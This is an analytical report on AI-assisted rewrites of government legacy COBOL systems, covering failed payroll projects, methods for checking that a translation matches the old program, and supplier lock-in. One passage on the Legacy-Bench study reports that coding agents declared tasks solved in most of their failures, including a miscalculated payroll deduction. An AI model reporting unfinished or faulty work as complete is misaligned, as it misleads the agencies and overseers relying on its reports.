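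He found that the department had not properly explained its pay rules to IBM and that IBM had not sought them out. The two sides took their starting model from the state's housing department, which had a much smaller and simpler workforce. They then argued over what the contract covered, and each round of changes added cost and delay.

Testing exposed many of the defects before launch. The managers lowered the pass criteria so that the project could move to the next stage, although the firm running the user tests had spelled out the risk. The managers feared that the old payroll system, whose supplier was ending its support, would collapse and leave the department unable to pay anyone, but nobody had properly examined how likely that was.

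Cheaper programming would have made little difference to the final bill. IBM received more than A$25 million, which was over four times the contract price but only a few percent of the A$1.2 billion total. Part of that total would have been spent on running any payroll for 80,000 people, but most of the avoidable cost came after launch, from clerks working around a system that did not fit the rules.

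### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009, Canada's federal government set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees. The department in charge, Public Services and Procurement Canada, chose a commercial package and hired IBM in 2011 to adapt it. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) covers the new system's development and rollout.

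The budget for the software was C$155 million, but in 2012 IBM said the work would cost C$274 million. The executives in charge did not consider asking for more money and instead looked for things to cut. They removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, and left some others untested. They also shortened the gap between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two.

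In June 2015 the project's managers cancelled a pilot with one department because the software had major defects and they had no time to reschedule without delaying the launch. The pilot would have shown how far the system was from ready.

Canada's federal pay system, Phoenix, went live in two stages, in February and April 2016. Auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions that pay advisors needed and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed testing and had not been retested. The share of employees with an error in their pay rose from 30 percent in April 2016 to 51 percent a year later. By June 2017 the government had more than C$520 million in outstanding pay errors, counting both overpayments and underpayments.

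The government had also planned to save about C$70 million a year, largely by cutting staff. It eliminated about 1,200 pay advisor positions in departments and replaced them with 550 posts, 460 of them for advisors, at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The auditors did not examine the events that led to this decision. But losing more than half of those posts just before the launch very likely slowed the correction of errors, which was part of the advisors' job.

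The auditors called Phoenix an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". Its full cost may never be public. In *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix*, the Public Service Alliance of Canada, a union whose members were affected, objects to a Treasury Board recommendation to stop reporting the figure.

### Britain's state savings bank

National Savings & Investments (NS&I), which raises money for the British government by selling savings products to the public, launched a programme in 2020 to modernize its operations and cut its running costs. The programme was rated "red", meaning that success appeared unachievable, in both 2022–23 and 2023–24. NS&I has been resetting it since 2024, but the reset had achieved little by February 2026, when the Committee of Public Accounts published *NS&I's transformation programme*.

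The committee concluded that NS&I lacked the skills for the job. It also criticised an over-ambitious timetable and a culture of good news, which can prevent an organisation from learning from its mistakes. NS&I has not cancelled the programme, so its final cost is unknown. The case is useful mainly because it is recent. The FBI made similar scheduling mistakes two decades earlier, and audits of the failures in between were publicly available.

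### Replacements that worked

Some large replacements succeed. Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe how Emirates Bank set out in 2006 to replace parts of its core banking system, the software that keeps customers' accounts. After 12 months of planning, the bank announced a merger that doubled the size of the project. It also had to switch over branches, cash machines, online banking and call centres all at once. The bank finished the work in November 2009, only 7 percent late and 18 percent over the original budget.

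The project's leaders resisted changes to the scope, divided the work into separate modules and kept the team together. They measured every activity against one target, the bank's readiness to go live. Phoenix's executives instead fixed the go-live date and accepted whatever level of readiness the project had reached by then.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia also replaced its old COBOL systems, at a much higher price. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (Lei, Zou and colleagues, 2025) cites the bank's five-year, $749.9 million migration as an example of how costly and complex such work is. That description is fair even though people usually count the migration as a success.

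Public bodies have also had successes, some of them within failed programmes. The FBI finished the new computers and network it had planned alongside the Virtual Case File by April 2004, slightly ahead of the original date, though it had received $78 million to speed up the work. In Queensland, another contractor had installed new finance systems in about a dozen agencies before IBM took over. The state had introduced its old health payroll system in stages over six years. The IRS also got its new tax engine into production, but several years late.

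These successful projects all had a limited scope, enough time, or both. Governments find each of these harder to arrange than banks do. A tax agency, for example, has to implement new tax laws even when they change the scope of a project, while a bank's managers can refuse such changes.

### Which causes cheaper code removes

Seven causes of trouble recur in these projects. Cheap code eases two of them, leaves three much as they were, and may well worsen the other two.

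| Cause | Where it did harm | Effect of cheaper code |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear rules | Queensland's pay combinations; the FBI's requirements | Eases it: models can read old code and documents, and prototypes expose mistakes early |
| Changing requirements | The FBI after September 11; the IRS after the 2017 tax law | Eases it: a change costs less to make, and shorter projects meet fewer changes |
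| Poor testing | Phoenix; Queensland | Leaves it: tests are cheaper to write, but managers can still ignore them |
| Weak control of the contractor | Queensland; the FBI | Leaves it, unless the agency uses the savings to build its own team |
| Bad data | The IRS | Leaves most of it: someone still has to decide which record is right |
| Rushed cutover | Phoenix; Queensland; NS&I's timetable | Probably worsens it: fast coding encourages short deadlines |
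| Lost staff | Phoenix; the IRS | Probably worsens it: expected savings justify early cuts |

AI could help most with unclear rules. Queensland's 24,000 pay combinations came from 12 awards and a handful of agreements, all in writing. A current model can read those in minutes and draft a list of rules for payroll staff to correct. It can also read the old program. But clerks had to step in on many of the old payroll's calculations, so some of the working rules existed only in what those clerks did each fortnight, and the department would have had to ask them.

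Changes in requirements also do less damage when code is quick to write, because a team can rewrite a module in an afternoon instead of renegotiating a contract. Fewer new laws will pass during a project that takes two years instead of nine. The risk is that managers will ask for more changes if they know the coding is quick, and each change still needs testing.

Testers found serious defects in both Phoenix and the Queensland payroll system, but managers launched them anyway, so better testing tools would not have saved either project. Models can help agencies by writing tests for old systems that have none, but they cannot stop executives from lowering the standard a system must meet before launch.

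Machine-written code does not by itself fix weak control of contractors. An agency that cannot tell whether IBM has understood its pay rules will also struggle to tell whether an AI supplier has. Queensland's officials feared that IBM would walk away, so they gave up a claim worth perhaps A$88 million in return for repairs to about 35 defects. Chesterman found no evidence that the payroll system would have collapsed without IBM. Cheap code helps an agency with skilled staff of its own, as in Alberta, because the agency can turn down a bad offer and build the system itself.

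According to the auditors, bad data did less harm than the other causes in the four failures, but it delayed the IRS engine. The Committee of Public Accounts also complains that British government data is often poor and hard to extract from old systems. A model can quickly write a conversion script and flag records that contradict each other, but it cannot determine which of two dates of birth is correct.

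AI may worsen two of the causes, those concerning time and people. When coding is quick, testing and cutover take up most of the schedule, and hurried managers have tended to cut those stages. The IRS's two-year goal and the reported plan to move Social Security's code within months suggest that some leaders have set their deadlines by the speed of the coding. An agency could instead spend the time it saves on longer parallel running, which would make an AI rewrite safer than any of the failed projects.

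Canada cut its pay advisors because the business case for its Phoenix pay system depended on the savings. A promised AI rewrite makes such cuts even more tempting, but they would remove the people who can tell whether the new system is right.

Judging by this record, the best argument for AI is that it makes failure cheaper. Governments continued bad projects partly because they had already put years and tens of millions of dollars into them. An agency that can produce a trial version for a few hundred thousand dollars can throw it away and try again. That should reduce extreme overruns, provided that the agency keeps the old system running until the new one is proven to work.

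### Famous failures and the cost of waiting

The four disasters are a biased sample because governments hold inquiries into failures, not successes. These cases can show how projects go wrong but not how often. The median project in the 2022 study was on budget, which supports this objection.

The study is also biased, however. Of the 367 companies approached, 29 agreed to share their data, and those were probably better managed than average. Some failures also stay hidden for years, as the faults in Britain's Post Office Horizon system did. GAO chose its ten systems before anyone knew how the projects would turn out, so its count of three out of ten does not depend on publicity. But it chose them because they were in bad shape, so they were probably harder to replace than most.

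Keeping an old system costs money. Kevin Walsh of GAO told a House Committee on Oversight and Accountability hearing that systems cost more to secure and maintain as they age (*Risky Business*, 2023). A failed replacement adds to this cost because the agency must keep paying for the old system while it starts again.

Walsh thought that replacing all the government's old IT would be a monstrous task and probably a waste of money, but that some modernizations are worth doing even though they cost more than they save. An agency therefore has to compare the cost of replacing each system with the cost of keeping it, and few can. In 2025 the Committee of Public Accounts asked DSIT to find a way to measure both the cost of dealing with old technology and the cost of failing to act.

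The danger of waiting can also be exaggerated, with bad results. Queensland's managers launched a broken payroll system because they feared the old one would fail. The state had known since at least May 2004 that the supplier's support would end in 2008. A later audit of the state's IT found no formal evidence of planning for more than half of the significant systems due for replacement within two years. Chesterman's first recommendation was that the state plan ahead for all its legacy systems, so that it would not have to replace the next one in a hurry.

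## Checking that the new program does what the old one did

An agency can reject a bad rewrite and order another only if it can tell that the rewrite is bad. It has an unusually good way to check because the old program still runs. Staff can run any case through both programs and compare the results, even if they have forgotten the rules the program follows.

The comparison also affects how much the agency depends on its supplier. If the agency can check a rewrite itself, it can accept code from any supplier instead of having to trust the seller's claim that the new program matches the old one.

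### What equivalence means

Two programs are equivalent if the new one gives the same outputs as the old one for every input that matters. People have to decide what matters. A difference in how the programs treat control characters may not matter if no real tax file contains any. The number of spaces in an internal log probably doesn't matter either, but it matters a great deal in a payment file that a bank's computer reads.

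A new program can match the old one exactly and still be wrong. If the old system has underpaid some widows since 1983 because a programmer misread the law, an equivalent system will go on underpaying them. The safest course is to copy the mistake first and correct it later as a separate change. If a team corrects mistakes while translating, it cannot tell whether a difference in output is a correction or a new fault.

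Some mistakes have to stay permanently because other software relies on them. Microsoft's Excel wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Microsoft copied the error from an older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, so that dates would match in both, and correcting it now would shift the dates in existing files. Government systems pass files to one another every night, and a receiving program may contain a line that compensates for an error in the sending program, so correcting the sender would break the receiver.

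### Where translations go wrong

Money calculations are the most common source of trouble. COBOL calculates with decimal digits, as people do on paper. Most modern languages default to binary fractions, which cannot hold a number like 0.29 exactly. A program that multiplies 0.29 by 100 this way gets slightly less than 29, and if it then drops the fraction, it gets 28. Java has a decimal type that avoids the problem, but the translator has to use it everywhere and state how many digits to keep at each step.

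COBOL also cuts numbers to fit the field sizes that programmers declare. When a result has too many decimal places, COBOL drops the extra ones unless the programmer asked for rounding. A number that is too big can lose its leading digits, so that 12,345 stored in a four-digit field becomes 2,345. An old program may depend on this apparent bug, for instance to make a counter go from 9999 back to 0000.

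The new program must reproduce the old file formats exactly. Old systems exchange fixed-width records, often with two digits packed into each byte and text in EBCDIC, IBM's encoding for letters and numbers. A receiving system may reject a whole file because one field is a byte short. The sort order also changes, because EBCDIC puts letters after digits on modern machines' encodings but before them in its own. A program that matches two sorted lists can therefore give wrong results even when every record in both is correct.

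Other rules were never written down, and some of these are not even in the program. *SEDCoT* describes a COBOL program that asks for two pieces of text and prints a word if they are the same. If the user types nothing, it still prints the word, because COBOL has already filled both fields with the same blank value. The C language doesn't do this, so a line-by-line translation into C behaves unpredictably.

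### A rounding mistake worth $42 million a year

The US retirement benefit has a short, public formula, which makes it a good test case. The Social Security Administration takes a worker's 35 best years of earnings, adjusts them for the growth of wages, and averages them into a monthly figure. For someone who turns 62 in 2026, the basic monthly benefit is:

- 90 percent of the first $1,286 of that average
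- 32 percent of the part between $1,286 and $7,749
- 15 percent of anything above $7,749

The agency rounds the result down to the next ten cents. It later rounds the payment itself down to a whole dollar.

Suppose a rewritten program rounds to the nearest ten cents instead. A worker with average earnings of $5,819 gets $1,157.40 from the first bracket and $1,450.56 from the second, for a total of $2,607.96. The old program rounds this down to $2,607.90 and pays $2,607. The new one rounds it to $2,608.00 and pays $2,608. These figures leave out early retirement, Medicare premiums and later increases. For a worker with average earnings of $5,825, the total is $2,609.88 and both programs pay $2,609.

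The formula runs only when a person first qualifies, but the agency applies the same rounding rule at the annual cost-of-living increase, which affects everyone. If the rewritten program made the same mistake there, about half of all beneficiaries would gain ten cents before the final rounding. For a tenth of those, or one beneficiary in 20, the extra dime would raise the final payment by a dollar a month. Over 70 million payments, that comes to $3.5 million a month, or $42 million a year. The overpayment would grow with each later increase, because the program would repeat the mistake every year.

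Anyone who compared only the two programs' totals would probably miss a $42 million difference, which is less than 0.003 percent of what Social Security pays out. Comparing individual payments would expose it quickly, because a random sample of 100 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one wrong payment. Half the amounts differ before the final rounding, so staff who compared those would need only seven cases for the same assurance. Comparing case by case makes it easy to find small errors that affect many people, but errors that affect very few people are much harder to find, however large they are.

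### How well models translate old code

In *Legacy-Bench*, Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes (2026) tested 12 combinations of AI model and agent software on hundreds of tasks in six old languages, 46 percent of them in COBOL. They work for Factory, which sells coding agents. Each agent got written instructions, source files and data, and hidden tests checked its work. The best combination solved 42.5 percent of the tasks and the worst 16.9 percent, though the same models scored above 70 percent on the usual tests in modern languages. The best combination solved 34.8 percent of the COBOL tasks, and translations from COBOL into Java, Rust or C++ rarely worked.

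The agent treated the task as solved in 97 percent of the failures. In one payroll task, it calculated a health deduction as $275 instead of $125, which also made the totals wrong, but 24 of the 29 tests still passed. Tchourakov and colleagues explain that a faulty Java program often stops with an error message that helps the agent find the fault, while a faulty COBOL program usually runs to the end and prints a plausible number. An agency therefore can't treat an agent's report that it has finished as evidence that the program works. The study gave each agent only one attempt, though, while real projects allow many.

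That was in April 2026. By late October, the independent tester Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) had results for 79 models on a different test. Each model must rewrite a working program in another language. Hidden tests compare the new program's behaviour with the original's, and a separate check gives zero to any submission that merely wraps the old program or has the expected answers written into it. The test uses 30 open-source programs in modern languages and ten in COBOL, which the models must turn into Java. All 40 count equally in the overall score.

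Vals AI gives the overall score and the average for the modern languages, and the COBOL score follows from those two, to within about 0.2 points:

| Model | Overall, % | Modern languages, % | COBOL to Java, % (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) | 17.3 | 10.8 | 36.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 35.0 | 23.8 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.6 | 37.5 | 70.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.1 | 60.1 | 39.9 |
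| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7 | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.2 | 67.6 | 69.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 69.9 |

Google's best score rose from 17 to 68 percent in about eight months. On COBOL, more than a dozen models, some cheap and some expensive, score within a fifth of a point of 70 percent, and none scores higher. Most likely, they pass every test on seven of the ten COBOL programs and score zero on the other three. When so many different models score exactly zero, the fault is probably in the tests, and Vals AI has since replaced this version with one that has revised test suites. If that explanation is right, good models already translate small COBOL programs well enough to pass all the tests, and the recent gains came almost entirely from the modern languages.

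This also means that only part of the difference between April and October is progress. GPT 5.4, one version later than the model that scored highest on Legacy-Bench, was already near the maximum score on the Vals AI programs. Legacy-Bench's COBOL tasks were harder, with more of the packed decimals and fixed-width files that real government systems use.

On the modern languages, many translations were mostly right, but few were equivalent to the original program. GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of the hidden tests on 89 of 120 translations. Vals AI reports that only Claude Fable 5 reproduced any program's tested behaviour in full, and it did so on just six. The models that pass the most tests don't always write the cleanest code, which Vals AI rates separately. A translation that passes 70 percent of its tests is a good first draft, and a cheap one at an average cost of $46 for the top model.

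OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, from October 2026, describes two further tests. The first, MultiLangBench, asks a model to build a database engine compatible with SQLite, a small and very widely used engine, from scratch in each of 20 languages. GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 87.4 percent of the tests (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*). The score suggests that the shortage of COBOL training examples matters less than it did. But an agency wants to move its programs out of COBOL, and this test measures how well a model writes new programs in old languages. OpenAI's other test is closer to what an agency needs, since the model has to translate an existing COBOL program into another language and keep its behaviour.

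All these programs are small, whereas the tax logic that the IRS converted ran to about 146,000 lines. On the other hand, the benchmarks hide their tests from the model, while an agency can let its supplier run the old program as often as needed. The scores are therefore a weak guide to whether a rewrite can succeed and a better guide to how many mistakes the testing has to find.

### How SEDCoT repairs its own mistakes

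SEDCoT shows how much better testing can get out of a weak model. It turns COBOL into C in three stages.

A model first translates the program, and any compiler errors go back to the model so that it can correct them.

The system then collects test inputs. It starts with GnuCOBOL, an open-source compiler that converts COBOL into C by fixed rules. This C is accurate but almost unreadable. For one small program that a person could write in about 20 lines, GnuCOBOL produces 283. A symbolic-execution tool can still analyse the C to find inputs that reach its different branches. A model reads the original COBOL and suggests more inputs. The system runs the COBOL program on all of them and records the outputs as the right answers.

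The last step is repair. The model receives each input that failed, with the expected and actual output, and gets two attempts to correct the code. If some inputs still fail, a technique called delta debugging shortens each one as long as it keeps failing. A long line of text with one stray control character might shrink to that character alone, which makes the cause obvious. The model then makes a final attempt. Shortening comes last because it can hide a bug. If "abc" and "ab" crash the program for different reasons, cutting "abc" down to "ab" loses one of the bugs.

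The researchers tried this on 319 short programs, with a median length of 32 lines, and tested each translation on 500 new inputs. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, passed 39 percent of the cases without help and 72 percent with the full system. No translation by any model passed all 500. Some inputs were deliberate junk that no real file would contain, so some of the failures wouldn't matter in production. Today's models are also far stronger.

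The finding about the tests will probably last longer than the scores. GPT-4o-mini passed 55 percent of the cases when only model-written tests guided its repairs and 66 percent when only symbolic-execution tests did, even though the model-written tests covered slightly more of the code's branches. A test can run a line of code without giving it the value that breaks it, and the models tended to suggest ordinary inputs, while the symbolic tool produced overlong and malformed ones. An agency should therefore not rely on the share of code that a supplier's tests cover, and should get some of its tests from a source other than the model that wrote the code.

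### Tests recorded from the old program

Tests recorded from the old program's behaviour are the cheapest of the three main checks and also the weakest.

Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, from September 2026, describes a careful check. The French AI company translated a European energy operator's underground reservoir simulator, 40,000 lines of Fortran, into C++. The program had no tests. Before translating anything, the team added routines to the old code that saved its internal state at points chosen by the client's engineers. In one run the Fortran calculated a gas density of 42.71834, and the C++ then had to give the same number. Saving intermediate values as well as final results shows where the new program first departs from the old one. An owner that keeps these values can also test the next company's rewrite against them, and an auditor can examine them.

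The hard part of comparing the two programs is choosing the inputs. Lingamneni (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, uses an AI agent to choose them. The COBOL program and its Java translation run side by side on ordinary computers, with stand-ins for the outside systems they would normally call, and the agent searches for inputs that make the program take new branches. When the search stalls, an analysis step finds the condition blocking it.

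Lingamneni tried the method on three programs of 430 to 4,114 lines, and the Java matched the COBOL in every accepted test. The tests ran nearly every branch of the two open-source programs and 91.9 percent of the branches in the third, which was modelled on production code. They can't show whether the Java matches the COBOL in the branches that never ran. In a benefits system, the untested branches would often be the exemptions and special cases.

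Government agencies can test the new program on decades of real cases, which a software laboratory lacks. Replaying ten years of claims through both programs covers combinations that no tester would think of. The team has to load the rates and rules that applied in each year. The agency will probably want to run the replay itself, since the archive is full of personal records.

### Parallel running

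During parallel running, the old system still makes the real payments while the new one processes the same cases. This tests the new system on real inputs, including the misspelled names, late files from other agencies and corrections to last year's records that come in during a normal month. The IRS ran its new tax engine this way before putting it into production.

Large numbers of differences are normal at first. If one payment in a thousand differs, an agency with 70 million payments has 70,000 differences to explain. Most will share a few causes, and AI can help sort them. For each cause, someone who knows the rules must decide which program is right, and sometimes it will be the new one.

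Systems that keep running balances are harder to check, because a small error in January's balance carries into February and the differences accumulate. The team can copy the old system's balances into the new one every month, which keeps earlier errors out of each comparison but hides mistakes that build up slowly. Under this method, Social Security's rounding error would look the same size every year when it would actually be growing. The team can instead let the new system carry its own balances, and then spend more time tracing where each difference began. A careful agency would do both by running two copies of the new system.

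A three-month parallel run in the spring doesn't test annual increases, tax statements or year-end closing, which each happen once a year. A full year is a reasonable minimum for a benefits system, but during that year the agency pays for two systems and must make every legal change in both.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the staff compare n cases and find no mismatch. The new program could still be wrong in cases they didn't check, and a simple calculation shows how often this could happen.

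If the program gets a fraction p of all cases wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that could still plausibly give a clean result is the p that makes this chance 5 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. By this "rule of three", if n cases produce no mismatch, the error rate is, with 95 percent confidence, no higher than about 3/n.

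| Clean cases | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong payments it allows in 70 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 210,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 percent | 2,100 |
| 1 million | 0.0003 percent | 210 |
| 210 million | about 0.0000014 percent | 1 |

A new program that matches the old one on a million test cases could still make up to about 210 wrong payments in 70 million, though the true number may be zero. Even 210 would be a very good result, because an agency could correct that many by hand if the people affected complained. By comparison, Canada's Phoenix pay system at its worst had errors in the pay of half the staff.

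The calculation assumes that the sample resembles the cases still to come, but a sample can easily leave out rare ones. If a rule applies to one beneficiary in ten million, seven people in all, a random sample of a million payments has about a 10 percent chance of including any of them. Comparing every payment for a month would catch all seven, but would still miss anything that doesn't happen that month, such as a leap day, a correction that reaches back 20 years or a law that takes effect next January.

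Comparing more months of payments helps less than the formula suggests. Three months give 210 million comparisons, but these are not separate tests, because nearly all of them concern the same people with the same figures. Errors also tend to be concentrated in complicated records, such as those of people with a disability, a foreign pension and two former marriages. The error rate for these people could be far higher than the average of three wrong payments in a million.

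A better plan is to sample cases under each business rule that the team extracted from the old code. If 300 cases under a rule show no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1 percent. When only seven people fall under a rule, staff can check all seven. But nobody will know to sample for a rule that is missing from the list, as with the telecoms exemption that one translation silently dropped. Comparing results for the whole caseload gives some protection against such omissions, and a proof gives more.

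### Machine-checked proof

A proof of equivalence covers every possible input, including those that have never occurred. For a small enough piece of code, equivalence can be proved by testing every input. The benefit formula above takes one whole-dollar number, which in 2026 cannot exceed $15,375, a twelfth of the yearly cap on earnings subject to Social Security tax. A computer can run every value from zero to 15,375 through both programs in less than a second and show whether they always agree on that formula. A full benefit record, with decades of earnings and family events, has far too many possible combinations to test this way.

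For larger pieces of code, a tool can turn both programs into mathematical formulas and use a solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, to look for an input on which they give different results. The solver either finds one, which the team can use as a test, or shows that none exists. Solvers often fail on loops and complicated arithmetic. A person or an AI model then has to write the proof step by step, and a small checking program verifies each step.

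The checker accepts only valid steps, so the agency doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. Even if its supplier's model wrote both the new code and the proof, the agency would need to trust only the checker and the statement that was proved.

Researchers in France have proved that their compiler, CompCert, preserves a program's behavior when it translates C into machine code. The main proof covers every program CompCert will ever translate, because the compiler follows fixed rules. Nobody can do the same for an AI model, so each program that a model translates needs its own proof. This used to be impractical for most software because specialists could spend years on a single proof, but AI is quickly reducing the work required. No government rewrite is yet known to have come with such a proof.

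Even a perfect proof can miss differences between the old system and the new one. It needs an exact mathematical description of the old language, and COBOL has many dialects whose compilers differ in small ways. GnuCOBOL, which SEDCoT uses as its standard of correctness, passes 9,700 of the 9,748 tests in an official suite, and a mainframe's own compiler might differ from it on other points too. The proof also doesn't cover the files, databases and clerks around the program, so it would have missed the pay rules that Queensland's clerks applied by hand.

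For most agencies, the practical course is to use proof or complete testing for the few thousand lines of code that decide how much money someone gets, and to run the old and new programs in parallel to check the rest.

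## Lock-in and the cost of changing supplier

An agency that can check a rewrite itself still has to pay to change supplier. The second premise of the dependence argument is that this cost rises when AI models write the code. A modernized system usually relies on several companies, and AI has a different effect on the cost of leaving each one.

### How much a supplier can overcharge

Lock-in means that an agency stays with a worse or more expensive supplier because switching would cost more than it would gain. An agency that renews a contract because it likes the product is not locked in, no matter how expensive leaving would be.

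Call the switching cost S. It includes converting programs and data, testing, retraining staff and paying two suppliers during the changeover. Suppose the current supplier charges m dollars a year more than a rival would for the same service, and the agency will need the service for another T years. Money paid later counts for less than money paid today, so the agency discounts the payments at a yearly rate r. In today's money, the extra payments add up to

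m/(1+r) + m/(1+r)² + … + m/(1+r)^T = m · (1 − (1+r)^−T) / r

The agency gains by leaving if this sum exceeds S. The highest yearly premium that a supplier can charge without losing the customer is therefore

m = S · r / (1 − (1+r)^−T)

If changing supplier costs $50 million, the discount rate is 5 percent and ten years remain, the ten annual premium payments have a present value of 7.72 times one payment. The supplier can therefore charge a premium of up to $50 million divided by 7.72, or about $6.5 million a year. Halving the switching cost would halve this maximum premium.

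| Switching cost | Highest yearly premium, 3 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $18.4 million | $6.5 million | $4.0 million |
| $25 million | $9.2 million | $3.2 million | $2.0 million |
| $5 million | $1.8 million | $0.6 million | $0.4 million |

An agency that looks only three years ahead, perhaps because its budget covers only that period, will accept a premium almost three times as high as an agency that looks ten years ahead would. This makes governments that fund IT a year at a time easy to overcharge.

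These figures are upper limits, and most suppliers will charge less. A supplier seldom knows exactly what switching would cost its customer, and it may not want a reputation for overcharging governments. It can also take advantage of lock-in without raising its price, for example by providing slower service.

The formula also explains why suppliers offer introductory discounts. A company that expects to collect a premium later can afford to give away up to S in advance to win the customer. Economists call this "bargains then rip-offs". If a buyer considers the whole deal at the start, the discount may offset the later premium. Governments often don't consider the whole deal, because one official accepts the discount and another pays for the renewal from a different budget.

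### Four suppliers an agency might want to leave

| Supplier | What changing involves |
|---|---|
| Maker of the old hardware | Translating the programs; converting data and file formats; rebuilding the nightly schedule of jobs; running old and new systems in parallel |
| Integrator | Getting the code, tests and documents, with the right to let another firm change them; teaching the new firm the system; overlapping contracts |
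| Cloud platform | Copying out the data; replacing services that only this platform sells; rewriting the set-up scripts; a new security approval |
| Model supplier | Adapting prompts, standing instructions and agent set-ups; checking the new model's work; a new contract and security approval; retraining staff |

An agency that moves its COBOL off a mainframe no longer depends on the hardware maker, which is usually the most expensive of the four suppliers to leave. But it may come to depend on a cloud platform and a model supplier that it didn't need before.

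*A Decade After Breaking Up Big IT* (Horton, 2025) describes a similar exchange in Britain, where the government set out in 2011 to break up its large IT contracts. Ministers adopted a presumption against deals worth more than £100 million, split the big contracts as they expired and told departments to prefer cloud services. By 2023–24, small and medium-sized firms were winning 44 percent of spending through G-Cloud, the government's catalogue of cloud services. But departments had to coordinate dozens of suppliers themselves, and the public sector was spending more than £1 billion a year on cloud services in a market dominated by a few very large companies.

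Chad Bond, whose firm Zaizi sells IT services to the government, told Horton that "integrator lock-in became platform lock-in". Zaizi competes with larger suppliers, and the article contains no evidence that departments now pay more than under the old contracts. Bond's explanation, which is more useful than his verdict, is that departments dismissed the integrators without hiring enough engineers and commercial staff to do their job.

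### What federal mainframe purchases showed

The best statistical evidence on lock-in in government computing is old. Greenstein's *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (1990; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 1993) studied more than 550 mainframe purchases by US federal offices between 1972 and 1983. It estimated how an office's existing equipment affected its choice among the five largest makers, controlling for the new computer's size and intended use.

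Having one of a computer maker's systems on site raised an office's odds of choosing that maker over another more than sevenfold. The amount the office had invested in the maker's equipment mattered far less. Unusually high values on every measure of that investment would together have raised the odds less than threefold. This fits a one-time switching cost, such as setting up a new operating system and training people to use it, that doesn't depend on the size of the office's computer room.

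IBM was an exception. About 90 percent of its private customers bought IBM again, against 60 to 80 percent for other makers, but federal offices left IBM unusually often. Greenstein found that this was mostly because of IBM's product line. Many offices still had IBM's 1400 series from the early 1960s, whose programs did not move easily to the 360 and 370 series that replaced it. Offices with a 360 or 370 chose IBM again about as often as other makers' customers stayed with their supplier. Many people instead blamed Congress, where the influential representative Jack Brooks was thought to prefer IBM's rivals.

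Greenstein could not separate switching costs from satisfaction, since an office may have bought from the same maker again because its last computer was good. But satisfaction alone would not easily explain why compatibility mattered so much. The purchases are also half a century old, and the offices were buying hardware, not code.

The finding still bears on AI rewrites, because a customer has little reason to stay with a supplier if staying means starting again. Any company's models can work with Java source code, so the code itself gives a model supplier almost no hold over an agency. Prompts and agent set-ups tie the agency to its supplier a little more closely. But when a supplier retires a model and its customers have to retest everything anyway, they are in the same position as the 1400 owners, who could switch suppliers for about what it cost to stay.

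A government can also reduce the premium by changing how it compares bids. Suppose a rival bids P. If the agency adds the switching cost, S, to the rival's bid, the incumbent can ask for almost P + S and still win. If the agency ignores switching costs, the incumbent has to bid below P, but the government may then pay S to switch for a very small saving. In the 1970s agencies complained that the government's central purchasing office was ignoring their conversion costs. *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* (Cabral and Greenstein, 1989) analysed this trade-off and found the arguments for counting the costs insufficient. If AI makes S small, the choice of rule matters less.

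### Does AI make it cheaper to leave?

The case that AI lowers switching costs is strongest when an agency wants to replace its integrator or hardware maker. An incumbent integrator's main advantage is that its people know the system. A rival has to include the cost of learning it in its price, and estimate that cost before seeing the code. A capable model can now read the whole program, list its rules, write tests and draft a translation. More than a dozen models already translate small COBOL programs about equally well, so the agency does not have to buy this help from the company that did the original work.

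The Bun migration suggests that model use is a minor cost. Testing, parallel running and security approval still take people and time, so the cost of changing supplier, S, will not fall to zero.

Suppose it costs an agency $50 million to leave its mainframe and the integrator that looks after it, and half of that is for reading and rewriting code. If AI removes almost all of that half, the highest premium the agency's current suppliers can charge falls from $6.5 million a year to $3.2 million. If the agency also takes on a model supplier that would cost $3 million to leave, that supplier could charge a premium of about $0.4 million a year, bringing the total to $3.6 million. The split is invented, but the total premium falls as long as leaving the model supplier costs less than the amount AI takes off the cost of leaving the mainframe and integrator.

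The opposing argument is that the agency had no model supplier before the rewrite, so any cost of leaving one is new. Engineers adjust their prompts to suit a particular model and connect their agents to testing and deployment tools through one company's software kit. Security officials approve a particular service, and staff get used to it.

Wright (2026), in *AI promise meets lock-in reality*, reports that 71 percent of 1,000 senior executives surveyed by IBM worried that changing AI vendors or models would be difficult. Among those who had switched or tried to, 75 percent found it difficult. They blamed data that was hard to move, the need to validate the new model, compliance rules and technical lock-in. IBM sells products to companies with these worries, so the percentages may be somewhat high.

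The survey also covers companies that use AI in their daily operations, where a new model may give customers different answers. Changing the model that maintains a tax program does not change the program. The agency runs the same tests on the next change whichever company's model wrote it, so it has far less to validate than those companies do. Prompts and standing instructions are ordinary text, which a rival's model can adapt in an afternoon. Getting new approvals and changing staff habits will probably cost the most.

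A bigger obstacle is that an incumbent can stop a rival's model from reading the system. The software company SAP tightened its rules in June 2026 to restrict outside AI agents and large-scale data extraction, while giving away its own AI tool until the end of the year. Analysts at the research firm Forrester described the tool as "free to adopt, priced to entrench". An agency whose data sits in a supplier's packaged product could face such rules even if it owns all its custom code.

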